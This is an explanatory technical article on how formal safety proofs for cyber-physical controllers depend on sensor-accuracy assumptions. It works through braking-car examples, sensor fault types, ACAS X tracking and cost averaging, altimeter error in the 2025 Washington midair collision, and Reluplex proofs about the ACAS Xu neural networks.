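# Trusted-sensor assumptions in verified cyber-physical systems

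## What a proof about a controller assumes about its sensors

A cyber-physical system combines a physical process with software that measures it and acts on it, as in an aircraft with a flight-control computer or a car with automatic brakes. Errors in such software can kill, so engineers sometimes go beyond testing and prove mathematically that a controller is safe, which is called formal verification. A proof covers every behaviour of a model of the system, including behaviours that no test would have reached. But it usually assumes that the values the controller reads equal the true physical state, or lie within a stated error of it. This premise is called the trusted-sensor assumption.

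Two aviation cases show why assumptions about sensors matter. Researchers have proved properties of the neural networks in an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, but the proofs concern the numbers that enter the networks, regardless of whether those numbers are accurate. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a flight-control function called MCAS pushed the nose down in response to a false reading from one sensor.

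### The control loop

The physical process has a true state, x, at every moment, such as a car's speed and its distance from the obstacle ahead. The software has no direct access to x. A sensor produces a measurement, y, and an estimator turns measurements into an estimate of the state, x̂ (read "x-hat"). The estimator may be a filter that smooths successive readings or a neural network that interprets camera images. The controller uses x̂ to compute a command, u. An actuator, such as a brake or a control surface, carries out the command, the state changes, and the cycle repeats.

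*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) writes this chain as three functions. With y for the measurement, they are:

y = p(x),  x̂ = q(y, e),  u = π(x̂)

Here e stands for error in perception, such as noise in a filter or mistakes that a neural network has learned. The true state x does not appear in the last function, so a controller given an estimate of 60 m computes the same command whether or not the estimate is correct. Better design of π alone cannot change that.

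Whether a theorem needs a premise about sensors depends on which part of the loop it covers. An open-loop property relates the controller's inputs to its output in a single evaluation, such as "if the estimated distance is 42 m or less, the command is to brake." It needs no premise about sensors because it concerns only the software. A closed-loop property describes how the controller and the physical process behave together over time, such as "the car never hits the obstacle." Proving it requires a model of how the car moves and a premise that ties x̂ to x. The Hamilton-Jacobi method just cited works on closed-loop properties. It checks whether a system stays safe up to a fixed time under the worst error signal and the worst outside disturbance that the model allows.

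### Assumption and guarantee

Closed-loop safety theorems have the form "if assumption A holds, the system satisfies G". Computer scientists call this an assume-guarantee claim. In the simplest proofs A is the equation x̂ = x, at all times. A more careful proof replaces it with

|x̂ − x| ≤ ε

where ε is a fixed bound on the error. This premise asks less of the sensor, so the theorem applies to more real machines. The price is caution, since the controller now has to be safe for every true state within ε of its estimate and must keep a larger margin.

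An implication is false only when its premise is true and its conclusion is false. A broken sensor makes the premise A false, so it cannot refute a theorem of this kind. But without A, the theorem implies nothing about G.

In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) distinguish an abstract guarantee Ĝ, which holds of a model, from an operational guarantee G, which holds of a real system in its real surroundings. They link the two with an assumption A about the model and system together. If the model satisfies Ĝ and A holds, then the system satisfies G. A theorem prover can prove that the model satisfies Ĝ, but whether A holds is an empirical question that someone has to investigate.

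### A braking car

A car travels at v = 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at b = 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/(2b) = 400/10 = 40 m. With an exact rangefinder, braking at 40 m is just enough to stop in time.

Suppose instead that the rangefinder errs by at most 2 m, and the rule becomes "brake when the reading falls to 42 m". By this assumption, the true distance at a reading of 42 m is between 40 m and 44 m. The car needs 40 m to stop, so it stops in time with 0 to 4 m to spare.

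Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved a much richer version of this with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that mix software decisions with continuous motion. Their robot steers, takes time to react, and may be accelerating when it learns of the obstacle. For a stationary obstacle, and with T for the reaction delay, A for the greatest acceleration and Δ for the greatest error in measured position, the robot may keep driving only while the measured distance exceeds

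v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(AT²/2 + Tv) + Δ

The middle term accounts for the distance the robot travels during the delay, plus the extra braking distance its added speed requires. If A and T are zero, the formula gives the same 42 m as for the simple car. If the car can accelerate at 2 m/s² and reacts within a tenth of a second, the threshold rises to about 44.8 m.

Suppose the rangefinder now sticks at 60 m. While the true distance is between 62 m and 58 m, the reading is still within 2 m of the truth, as the proof assumes. Below 58 m that assumption fails, so the proof is still correct but no longer applies. At 58 m, the car has 18 m, or 0.9 seconds, before it passes the last point from which it could stop. Because the reading stays at 60 m, above the 42 m braking threshold, the controller does not brake, and the car hits the obstacle at its full speed of 20 m/s.

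In the robot proof by Mitsch and colleagues, the model assigns the measured position an arbitrary value at each cycle, then tests whether that value lies within Δ of the true position. In the logic they use, a run that fails a test aborts, and the safety theorem covers only the runs that continue. A run with a stuck sensor aborts at the 58 m mark, so the theorem holds without covering the crash.

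If a premise is false, the proof's guarantee no longer holds, but a crash is not certain either. If the rangefinder reads 5 m too short, the error is more than twice what the proof allows, yet the car brakes at 47 m and stops 7 m early. Whether the outcome is harmless depends on the error's direction, size and timing, none of which the proof covers.

The example also implicitly assumes that the speedometer is accurate. Stopping distance grows with the square of v, so a car travelling at 21 m/s while its speedometer shows 20 needs 44.1 m to stop instead of 40 m. This 5 per cent error in speed adds 4.1 m, more than the 2 m margin that the designer set aside for errors in range. Mitsch and colleagues treat uncertain velocity as a separate case with its own bound.

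### Weaker premises

A fixed error bound is coarse, and control theorists have refined it, with much of the work using control barrier functions. A barrier function depends on the system's state. It is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, and the controller may issue only commands that keep it from turning negative. *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021) adds a term for measurement error to that condition. The error bound may vary with the measurement, so a camera could have a wider bound in fog than in clear air. When the error is zero, the condition reduces to the ordinary one for an exactly known state.

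*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) also describes what happens as the error grows. Below a certain threshold of error, the original safe region remains safe. Above it, the guarantee weakens gradually and covers only an enlarged region. The braking car is roughly analogous. If the range error can reach 3 m where the designer allowed for 2 m, the car may need up to 1 m more road than it has. A guarantee that weakens gradually is useful when a sensor is somewhat less accurate than its data sheet specifies. It helps little when the rangefinder is stuck at 60 m, because the error keeps growing until impact.

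Cameras pose a harder problem, because nobody can write down what an image-interpreting neural network should compute for each image. One way to address this is a perception contract. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) explains that engineers replace the perception module with a simpler bounding model, which must contain everything the real module could output over some part of the environment. They then prove that the loop stays safe with the bounding model in place. Researchers have built such contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing. The lane-keeping proof is rigorous, but it assumes that the bounding model contains the module's behaviour, and that assumption rests on the data.

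Li and colleagues reviewed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on control, verification and runtime assurance, and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees, most commonly of safety. Assumptions about sensing and perception made up 8.5 per cent of the assumption labels, against 53.8 per cent for assumptions about the model. They interpret this to mean that many analyses rely on accurate sensing without stating it. That seems right, though the figure probably understates the attention researchers give to sensors, because the survey left out the security literature and the coders found some perception assumptions within broader modelling assumptions. One paper in the set proves safety on the explicit condition that at most k of every m consecutive measurements are missing, which an engineer can check against a log file.

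### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification from validation, and the car's designer could fail at either. In NASA's usage, verification shows that a product complies with each "shall" statement in its written requirements, and validation shows that it accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment. DO-254, the standard for airborne electronics, defines validation slightly differently, as the process of determining that the requirements are correct and complete, according to a Siemens white paper that quotes it. Under either definition, checking the assumptions behind a proof is part of validation. The braking controller passes verification, but its designer wrongly assumed that the rangefinder would always be within 2 m of the true distance.

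Mitsch and colleagues note that a proof can show that a model has no bugs but not whether the model is realistic. According to John Rushby, a computer scientist at the Californian research institute SRI, formal verification establishes that one formal model, usually of the implementation, is consistent with another, usually of the specification. Someone still has to argue that the first model matches the real machine, that the second captures what people wanted, and that the assumptions hold. Rushby applied this distinction to MCAS while investigators were still studying the two 737 MAX accidents. He wrote that, as far as anyone then knew, the software met its requirements and the flaws lay in the function's conception and design.

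*Safety Issues and Shortcomings With Requirements Definition, Validation, and Verification Processes* (DeSalvo and Fogarty, 2016), a report by a Boeing company for the US Federal Aviation Administration, studied eight real scenarios in digital avionics and sorted their causes into four groups. One group is incomplete, incorrect or missing requirements, and another is incorrect implementation of correct requirements. A proof of the code against its specification would catch an incorrect implementation but not a missing requirement, such as one for what to do when a sensor fails.

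The value of ε also needs validation. Mitsch and colleagues suggest taking it from the sensor's specification or from experiments, both of which describe a working sensor. If the evidence is statistical, so is the guarantee. For example, if the 2 m bound holds throughout 99.9 per cent of approaches, the theorem supports a claim of safety for at least 99.9 per cent of them and no claim about the rest.

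### How sensors fail

Balaban, Saxena and colleagues, in *Modeling, Detection, and Disambiguation of Sensor Faults for Aerospace Applications*, define a sensor fault as an unexpected deviation in a sensor's output when nothing is wrong with what it measures. They note that the field has no agreed names for the kinds of fault, so the table uses common ones. The middle column follows their equation for each fault, where they give one, but omits the noise term. The last column applies each fault to the otherwise exact rangefinder of a car that brakes when the reading falls to 42 m.

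| Fault | Reading for a true value x | Effect on the braking car |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | x + β, with β constant | With β = 5 m it brakes at 37 m and hits at about 5.5 m/s |
| Drift | x + β(t), with β changing over time | At 1 cm per hour the error leaves the 2 m bound after 200 hours |
| Scaling | α·x | With α = 1.25 it brakes at 33.6 m and hits at 8 m/s |
| Stuck value | a constant C | With C = 60 m it never brakes and hits at 20 m/s |
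| Spike | x, with a brief outlier | An upward spike of 0.1 s at the braking point costs 2 m |
| Dropout | zero, or no value | A zero makes it brake at once, perhaps for nothing |

The outcome in the last row depends on how the software handles a missing value. If it treats the value as zero, the car stops. If it keeps using the last good value, the dropout has the same result as the stuck value already described. Balaban and colleagues add intermittent faults, which come and go at random and can take any of these forms, and rate them the hardest to diagnose.

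The physical causes of sensor errors are mostly ordinary. A strain gauge comes partly unstuck from its surface and develops a bias or a scaling error. Long exposure to high temperature alters the metal of a thermocouple, and its reading drifts. Slow drift is hard to notice because it happens over a longer time than the motion being controlled, so the reading looks reasonable at any given moment.

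Two further kinds of fault matter because they defeat the obvious remedy of installing several sensors and comparing them. In a common-cause fault, one cause makes several supposedly independent sensors fail together. *Automatic drift correction through nonlinear sensing*, a paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, gives the example of sensors that drift because of the medium they sit in, several of which are likely to drift at similar rates. Three rangefinders that all read 5 m too long agree with one another, and the car still brakes at 37 m.

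In a Byzantine fault, different receivers get different values from the same source. A failing transmitter might send a voltage halfway between the levels for 0 and 1, which one computer reads as 0 and its neighbour as 1. Suppose the car's main computer receives a distance of 60 m while its backup receives 40 m. Both values are plausible, and neither computer can tell from its own value that the other received a different one. The bound |x̂ − x| ≤ ε does not properly describe this situation, because there is no single x̂.

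### The basic sensors of an aircraft

An airliner measures its own motion largely through the air around it, and most of the relevant instruments are simple.

- The angle-of-attack vane is a small fin on the side of the nose that turns to line up with the airflow, and so measures the angle between the oncoming air and a reference line on the wing or fuselage.
- The pitot tube faces forward and measures the total pressure of the oncoming air, which rises with speed.
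- The static port is a small opening flush with the fuselage skin that picks up the pressure of the surrounding air, from which instruments derive altitude.
- The radio altimeter sends radio waves downwards and works out the height above the ground from their echo.
- The inertial unit contains gyroscopes, which measure rotation, and accelerometers, from which a computer works out attitude, speed and position by adding up small changes over time.
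- The air-data computer combines the pressures with other measurements, such as air temperature, to produce the airspeed and altitude that displays and automatic systems use.

Angle of attack differs from pitch, the angle between the wing and the horizon, and as Rushby points out, measuring it requires some kind of vane out in the wind, exposed to anything else in the air. The inertial unit needs no contact with the air, but a small constant bias in an accelerometer produces a growing error in speed and a faster-growing error in position. Avram, Zhang and Campbell, who study small drones with cheap inertial units, report that temperature changes and vibration often cause such bias, along with excessive noise. Airliners carry far better units, but errors from a constant bias accumulate in the same way.

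The instruments also share inputs. Airspeed comes from the difference between pitot and static pressure, and altitude comes from static pressure alone, so one blocked static port makes both readings wrong.

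## How ACAS X turns surveillance data into the state its logic reads

An aircraft's transponder, a radio that answers queries from radars and other aircraft, transmits the altitude its altimeter measures. Collision-avoidance systems on nearby aircraft use that altitude to work out whether their own pilots should climb or descend. Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). Engineers developed the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) to succeed it, with versions for airliners (ACAS Xa), unmanned aircraft (ACAS Xu) and helicopters (ACAS Xr).

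Both systems act mostly in the last minute before a possible collision, when air traffic control and the pilots' lookout have failed to keep two aircraft apart. Engineers call the aircraft carrying the system the ownship and the other aircraft the intruder. A traffic advisory is an alert to the crew to look for the intruder, and a resolution advisory is an instruction on how to manoeuvre. The usual measure of failure is a near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other.

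### Measuring where the intruder is

TCAS finds an intruder by interrogating its transponder every five seconds, or every second when the threat is greater. The reply's delay gives the range, and the reply contains the intruder's altitude. Bearing is harder to measure because the ownship infers it from small differences in the signal's strength and phase. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that the resulting errors are correlated in time. If one bearing is too far left, the next probably is too, so averaging a few readings does not remove the error. At a range of 3 nautical miles, an error of 5 degrees puts the intruder about 1,600 ft to one side of its true position, more than three times the horizontal NMAC distance.

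The second source is ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast). An aircraft with ADS-B works out its own position by satellite navigation and broadcasts it at least once a second, along with its altitude and velocity. The broadcast gives the ownship the intruder's direction of travel. TCAS cannot measure this direction precisely enough to display it, according to *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) final report on a collision in Washington. But using ADS-B makes the ownship depend on the intruder's navigation equipment, so ACAS X checks the broadcasts against transponder replies. If the broadcasts prove invalid, it can still issue advisories from the replies alone.

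Gliders and ultralights may have no transponder, in which case an aircraft needs its own radar or cameras to detect them. Radar measures range from the delay of an echo, but Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, report that early airborne radar could not estimate an intruder's altitude accurately, which was one reason developers turned to transponders. A camera measures direction well, but a single image gives little information about distance.

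Ground radar mainly serves air traffic controllers, but ground stations can also rebroadcast its tracks to cockpit traffic displays. This helps when an intruder has a transponder but no ADS-B. The altitude in these tracks still comes from the intruder's transponder. A transponder reply, a controller's screen and a cockpit display may therefore show the same altitude for an aircraft because all three figures came from one altimeter.

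Transponders also report altitude in steps, which were 100 ft on the Army helicopter in the Washington collision. Rounding to the nearest 100 ft adds an error of up to 50 ft to the altitude, and it distorts the calculated vertical rate more. An intruder climbing steadily at 500 ft per minute takes 12 seconds to cross one step. If software subtracted each second's altitude from the next, it would compute a climb rate of zero for 11 seconds and then 6,000 ft per minute for one.

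### From measurements to a belief state

ACAS X smooths such jumps in its surveillance and tracking module. The module typically uses a Kalman filter, an algorithm that predicts the intruder's current position, compares the prediction with the new measurement, and corrects its estimate by an amount that depends on how noisy the sensor usually is. According to Katz and colleagues, the module first builds a separate track from each surveillance source, then matches tracks that belong to the same aircraft by its identification code or by the distance between them, and finally passes on the information from the best source for each aircraft.

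*ACAS X* (Rosenkrans, 2014) reports that engineers can add a new sensor without rewriting the logic that chooses advisories, because the module converts every sensor's data into a common format. TCAS lacks this flexibility because its logic makes strong assumptions about the errors of one kind of transponder surveillance. ACAS X accepts any source that meets specified performance criteria. In the assume-guarantee terms used earlier, those criteria are part of the assumption A. A nine-month evaluation of ACAS Xa in ordinary operations showed that the tracker's algorithms needed further adjustment.

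The module outputs a belief state, a probability distribution over the possible states of the encounter. ACAS X represents it as a finite set of samples, each a complete state sᵢ with a weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. The system updates the distribution every second using new measurements, a model of how aircraft move and a model of sensor error. TCAS instead uses a single best estimate and handles uncertainty through special rules, such as withholding a resolution advisory when an intruder's track is very uncertain.

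### The seven variables

The state has to be compact because engineers compute the best action for every combination of values in advance. Even with few variables, the 2012 design could require 10 million states. For climb and descend advisories, ACAS X uses five variables: the relative altitude of the two aircraft, the vertical rate of each, the time until they lose horizontal separation, and the previous advisory. ACAS Xu can also issue turn advisories, for which it uses seven variables.

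| Variable | Meaning | Usual origin |
|---|---|---|
| r | Range to the intruder | Delay of transponder replies, or ADS-B position |
| θ | Bearing of the intruder from the ownship | Antenna signals, or ADS-B position |
| ψ | Intruder's heading relative to the ownship's | Movement of the track, or ADS-B velocity |
| v₀ | Ownship's speed | Ownship's instruments |
| v₁ | Intruder's speed | Movement of the track, or ADS-B velocity |
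| τ | Time until the aircraft lose vertical separation | Altitudes and vertical rates of both aircraft |
| a_prev | Previous advisory | The system's own memory |

Only the previous advisory is independent of sensors. Altitude is not in the list, but it affects the turn logic through τ, the time until vertical separation is lost. If two aircraft are 500 ft apart vertically and closing at 20 ft per second, and separation is lost within 100 ft, then τ is 400/20 = 20 seconds. A 100 ft error in one altimeter changes τ to 15 or 25 seconds, depending on the direction of the error.

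### Averaging the costs

For each state s and advisory a, ACAS X stores a number Q(s, a), the expected future cost of issuing a in state s. Engineers calculate these costs with dynamic programming, working backwards step by step from the moment of potential collision. A near mid-air collision (NMAC) has a very large cost. An advisory has a small cost, to discourage needless alerts. In the design that Rosenkrans describes, the cost of an advisory was one hundredth that of an NMAC. The calculation allows for random accelerations by the intruder and varying delays in the pilot's response.

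During flight, the system does not know which sample is the true state, so it averages their costs:

cost(a) = Σ wᵢ Q(sᵢ, a)

It then adds penalties for factors the table leaves out, such as the danger of descending near the ground, and selects the advisory with the lowest total. Engineers call the averaging method QMDP.

The costs in the example below are invented. Both aircraft are in level flight, and the tracker gives three possible heights of the intruder above the ownship.

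| Intruder's height above ownship | Weight | No advisory | Descend | Climb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ft | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| 200 ft | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| 300 ft | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Weighted average | | 0.16 | 0.035 | 0.45 |

The weighted average strongly favours a descent because there is a one-in-four chance that the intruder is only 100 ft above, where doing nothing carries a heavy penalty. A system that looked up only the mean height, 200 ft, would ignore that chance and issue no advisory.

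### What the averaging assumes

The weights are useful only if they match how often each state occurs. In *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010) proposed that engineers focus on building models of sensors, pilots and aircraft and let computers optimise the logic. They argued that such models should be straightforward to justify because operational data can support them. This argument is strong for everyday noise but weaker for rare faults, which may hardly appear in the data. ACAS X therefore relies on an accurate model of sensor errors instead of assuming that the sensor is accurate.

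QMDP also assumes that the present uncertainty about the state will be gone after the next action, because it averages Q(s, a) values calculated as if the system knew the exact state at every later step. This is reasonable when fresh measurements arrive every second with independent errors, but less so when bearing errors persist from one reading to the next. QMDP also does not score an action higher for making the intruder easier to locate.

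A constant bias causes a different problem, because it moves all the samples together. Suppose the intruder's altimeter in the example reads 100 ft too high. The tracker places the samples at 200, 300 and 400 ft, with the same weights as before. If the costs at 400 ft equal those at 300 ft, the average cost is 0.005 for no advisory and 0.0225 for a descent. The system issues no advisory, although with correct altitudes it would have told the pilot to descend. More readings from the same altimeter would narrow the distribution around the wrong height.

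A false track, whether from a malfunction or from deliberately false transponder signals, has the same effect if its successive positions are consistent with a real aircraft's motion. The distribution covers the errors that its designers put in the sensor model. It puts no weight on the true state if the model treats that state as practically impossible.

### Altimeter error in the Washington collision

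On 29 January 2025, a US Army UH-60L helicopter and a regional jet collided 278 ft above sea level near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The recorded radio altitudes of the two aircraft at impact agreed to within 10 ft. But the NTSB found that the helicopter's barometric altitude, which comes from air pressure, was about 100 ft lower than the other recorded values. It was also 80 to 100 ft below the known elevations at places where the helicopter had taken off and landed.

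Investigators then flew three similar helicopters with cameras pointed at the instruments, and all three barometric altimeters read below true altitude. The Army added up the errors that its specifications allowed:

- Instrument error accounted for 20 to 45 ft.
- Position error accounted for another 50 ft at 100 knots on a helicopter with external fuel tanks mounted on stub wings, like the one in the accident. This error arises because airflow around the helicopter, including the downwash from its rotor, changes the pressure at the static ports.
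- Air temperature on the day of the test accounted for 36 ft.

The first two effects total 70 to 95 ft, and all three total 106 to 131 ft. The NTSB concluded that these effects could explain the discrepancy even with the altimeters and pressure system within specification. For anyone choosing an error bound ε, this explanation is more troubling than the faulty altimeter described in *Fatal Discrepancy* (Brotak, 2026), because every component can meet its tolerance while the total error is much larger than any one tolerance. The annual inspection of the pressure system would not have revealed the rotor's contribution, because mechanics do the inspection on the ground with the rotor stopped.

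In slides for its January 2026 board meeting, the NTSB (2026) concluded that the crew probably saw an altimeter reading 100 ft below their true altitude and believed they were at or below their route's maximum, when in fact they were above it. It listed the Army's failure to make pilots aware of altimeter tolerances among the causes of the accident, along with the placement of the helicopter route, overreliance on pilots seeing each other and the workload in the control tower. The Army's own investigation also cited altitude discrepancies, as Ryan (2026) reported in *Army Report IDs Failures in DCA Midair Collision*.

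The same kind of error can reach another aircraft's collision-avoidance system. The helicopter's transponder transmitted the altitude supplied by its right-hand altimeter. Transponders report altitude relative to a standard sea-level pressure, so unusual weather shifts both aircraft's figures by nearly the same amount, and the error mostly cancels when a system subtracts one from the other. Instrument and position errors are specific to each aircraft and do not cancel. The recorded barometric altitudes differed by about 100 ft when the aircraft collided, although the helicopter's recorder used a separate pressure transducer, not the altimeter connected to the transponder.

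The jet's TCAS worked as designed, and the NTSB's findings contain no evidence that this error interfered with it. TCAS issued a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before impact but no resolution advisory, because it suppresses those below 900 ft during descent to avoid nuisance alerts. The false altitude misled the helicopter's crew, who had no integrated collision-avoidance system.

### Standards and deployment

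ACAS Xa has had performance standards since 2018. The standards body RTCA publishes the current US edition, DO-385A, which includes the logic as computer code. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) covers ACAS Xa equipment in an order called TSO-C219. But European regulators did not recognise the system until March 2025, and Boeing and Airbus would not install equipment they could not certify for Europe.

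When the NTSB issued its report in January 2026, no ACAS Xa system was in service. The FAA stopped certifying new TCAS designs in 2022, but manufacturers may still produce existing ones, and no rule requires airlines to switch to ACAS Xa. The evidence for switching comes largely from simulation. FAA studies cited by the NTSB found that ACAS Xa improves safety by 20 per cent over TCAS and reduces alerts by 65 per cent.

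ACAS Xr is still in development, and its standards are in draft. The Air Current reported that the US Army was testing components and planned to begin installing the system in 2027 if Congress funded it. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026) presents the NTSB's simulations of ACAS Xa and ACAS Xr in the circumstances of the Washington accident. ACAS Xa on the jet would have given a traffic advisory 8 seconds earlier than TCAS did. Allowing it to issue resolution advisories down to 300 ft reduced the risk of an NMAC by more than 90 per cent. A developmental ACAS Xr on the helicopter reduced the risk by more than 50 per cent without any change to the jet's TCAS. The NTSB has recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on new aircraft, retrofit existing ones and evaluate lower altitude limits.

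### A single point for the neural networks

The early ACAS Xu prototype, which differs from the standardised system, uses neural networks trained to approximate the table of costs for turn advisories, because a network needs much less memory than the table. As verified, the prototype receives one value for each of the seven variables. It receives no belief state and no weights on possible states, so any uncertainty about the intruder is lost before the network runs.

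An engineer could restore the averaging by running the networks on every sample and combining their outputs, but only some proofs about single points would then carry over. If one advisory has the lowest cost at every sample, it also has the lowest average cost, whatever the weights. But a proof that the network always advises a turn, in either direction, may not carry over. Suppose two samples are equally likely, one with the intruder on the right and one with it on the left. Turning left costs 0 in the first and 1 in the second, turning right costs 1 and 0, and flying straight costs 0.1 in both. The network advises a turn at each sample, but the average costs are 0.5 for either turn and 0.1 for flying straight, so the averaged system advises no turn.

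## What has been proved about the ACAS Xu networks with exact inputs

The cost table that the ACAS Xu networks replace takes up hundreds of gigabytes at full resolution. Downsampling reduced it to just over 2 GB, which is still too large for an aircraft's computers. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) gives 512 MB as the memory of a current flight management computer. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that 45 small networks that approximate the table fit in less than 3 MB.

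Of the seven variables already described, the previous advisory and the time τ until vertical separation is lost only select which network runs. There are five possible previous advisories and nine values of τ between 0 and 100 seconds, hence 45 networks. The selected network takes the other five variables (range r, bearing θ, relative heading ψ and the speeds v₀ and v₁) as inputs and computes a score for each of five advisories:

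- clear of conflict (no turn needed)
- weak left or weak right (a turn at 1.5 degrees per second)
- strong left or strong right (a turn at 3 degrees per second)

The system selects the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has six layers of 50 nodes between its input and output. Each node computes a weighted sum of its inputs using fixed weights, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. This operation, max(0, z), is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Each network has 13,305 weights and constants, so the 45 networks hold about 600,000 numbers, or 2.4 MB at four bytes each.

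A network approximates the table and also scores inputs between the table's grid points, where the table has no entry. Developers had tested earlier versions of the logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations cannot cover every input in a continuous range.

### How Reluplex searches for a violation

To prove that a network produces an acceptable output for every input in some region, the program Reluplex searches the region for an input whose output is unacceptable. If it finds one, that input is a counterexample. If it rules out every possibility, the property holds.

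The ReLUs make verification hard because each of the 300 nodes can either pass on its sum (active) or return zero (inactive), which allows 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 10⁹⁰. For any one combination, the network is a set of linear equations that the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, can solve quickly. Reluplex avoids checking most combinations by allowing values that temporarily break the ReLU rule and correcting them as the search continues.

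A network with two ReLUs illustrates the method. Let its output be y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and suppose the claim is that y stays below 0.5 for every x between 0 and 1. Reluplex searches that range for an x where y is at least 0.5. It starts with every value at zero. Since y is too small, it raises y to 0.5, and raises the first node's output to 0.5 to keep the sum correct. That node now breaks the ReLU rule because its input is still zero, so Reluplex raises the input to 0.5 and then x to match. All the constraints now hold, so x = 0.5 refutes the claim. Reluplex found this counterexample without considering any node's two cases separately.

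To prove that y never reaches 1.5 for x between −1 and 1, Reluplex may have to split the problem, because each node can output as much as 1 and simple bounds would allow y = 2. If the first node is active, then x is at least 0, the second node outputs 0, and y = x, which is at most 1. If the first node is inactive, then y = −x, which is also at most 1, so y stays below 1.5 in both cases.

On the ACAS Xu networks, Reluplex split on a node only after five attempts to repair it. It also kept tightening the bounds on each node's value, and splitting on about a tenth of the nodes often settled all the others. With a four-hour limit, it solved all eight simple test queries, while none of the five general-purpose solvers tested solved more than three.

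The results can be called proved only with a reservation, because Reluplex used ordinary floating-point arithmetic for speed. It periodically checked the accumulated rounding error and corrected it when it grew too large, but Katz and colleagues state that this does not guarantee soundness.

### The ten properties

The properties φ1 to φ10 describe what a sensible collision-avoidance system should do in particular regions of the input space.

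| Property | Claim | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the score for clear of conflict is at most 1,500 | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out for 4 |
| φ2 | Same region: clear of conflict never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| φ3 | Intruder close ahead and approaching: never clear of conflict | 42 | Proved for all |
| φ4 | Intruder close ahead, flying away but slower: never clear of conflict | 42 | Proved for all |
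| φ5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved |
| φ6 | Intruder far enough away: clear of conflict | 1 | Proved |
| φ7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| φ8 | Large vertical separation after a weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | False |
| φ9 | Intruder nearby after a weak right: strong left | 1 | Proved |
| φ10 | Distant intruder after a strong left: clear of conflict | 1 | Proved |

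Six of the ten therefore held on every network tested. Later papers sometimes report this less precisely. Christensen and colleagues, for example, write that Reluplex proved a set of ten. The 41 proofs of φ1 took about 110 hours in total, while the 42 proofs of φ3 took less than 8. The region for φ7 spans the network's whole input range, which helps explain the timeout.

The two false properties failed for different reasons, and in each case the developers had to judge whether to change the network or the property. They decided that φ2 was too strict and the networks were right. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may continue to favour a turn even when the intruder is far away. For φ8, Reluplex found an input on which the network's output differed from the lookup table it was supposed to reproduce. Simulations had already suggested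 this discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network.

Solvers have since become much faster. In *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), tools typically settled individual ACAS Xu queries in seconds or tens of seconds.

Proving selected properties leaves the rest of the table unchecked. Engineers can instead build a safety net to make the system agree with the whole table. They compare the network with the table, store the entries it gets wrong in a small supplementary table, and have the system consult that table first. Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for HCAS and VCAS, two simplified open-source systems modelled on early ACAS X prototypes. The networks reproduced at least 97 per cent of the data and the supplementary tables supplied the rest, so the combined system matched the original table at every grid point.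 For HCAS, which issues turn advisories, the combined system was almost three orders of magnitude smaller than the original table. The guarantee does not cover states between grid points, and the original table may itself be wrong about an encounter.

### What φ3 quantifies over

Written as a formula, with f for the score of each advisory, φ3 is:

∀ r, θ, ψ, v₀, v₁ ∈ ℝ:
(1500 ≤ r ≤ 1800 ∧ −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 ∧ ψ ≥ 3.10 ∧ v₀ ≥ 980 ∧ v₁ ≥ 960)
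⇒ f(clear of conflict) > min(f(weak left), f(weak right), f(strong left), f(strong right))

The distances are in feet, the angles in radians and the speeds in feet per second. The formula means that whenever all five inputs are in these ranges, at least one turn scores better than "clear of conflict". The symbol ∀ ("for all") ranges over real numbers, and the formula has no term for an aircraft. Suppose an intruder is dead ahead at 1,600 ft, but the tracker puts it at a bearing of 0.2 radians. The network then receives an input outside the region, so φ3 remains true but guarantees nothing about this encounter. Conversely, if a false track puts the inputs inside the region, the network commands a turn, as φ3 requires, to avoid an aircraft that does not exist.

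Even with perfect inputs, φ3 guarantees less than its description suggests. Aircraft flying head-on at these speeds close at 1,940 ft/s or more, so they cover 1,800 ft in under a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the ownship only about 22 ft sideways. Aircraft at the same altitude need 500 ft of horizontal separation to avoid a near mid-air collision (NMAC), so a turn that starts at 1,800 ft is far too late. The proof is still useful because it rules out missing alerts in the region where the networks should be alerting. Determining whether they alert early enough requires analyzing the closed loop.

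### Safe regions for a whole class of controllers

In 2015, Jeannin and colleagues worked out which ACAS X advisories are safe in which states, independently of any particular controller. They modelled ACAS X as a hybrid system, in which software makes decisions at separate moments while the aircraft move continuously. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) describes their result as a provably safe envelope, a rule that defines the allowed actions in each state and leaves the controller free to choose among them.

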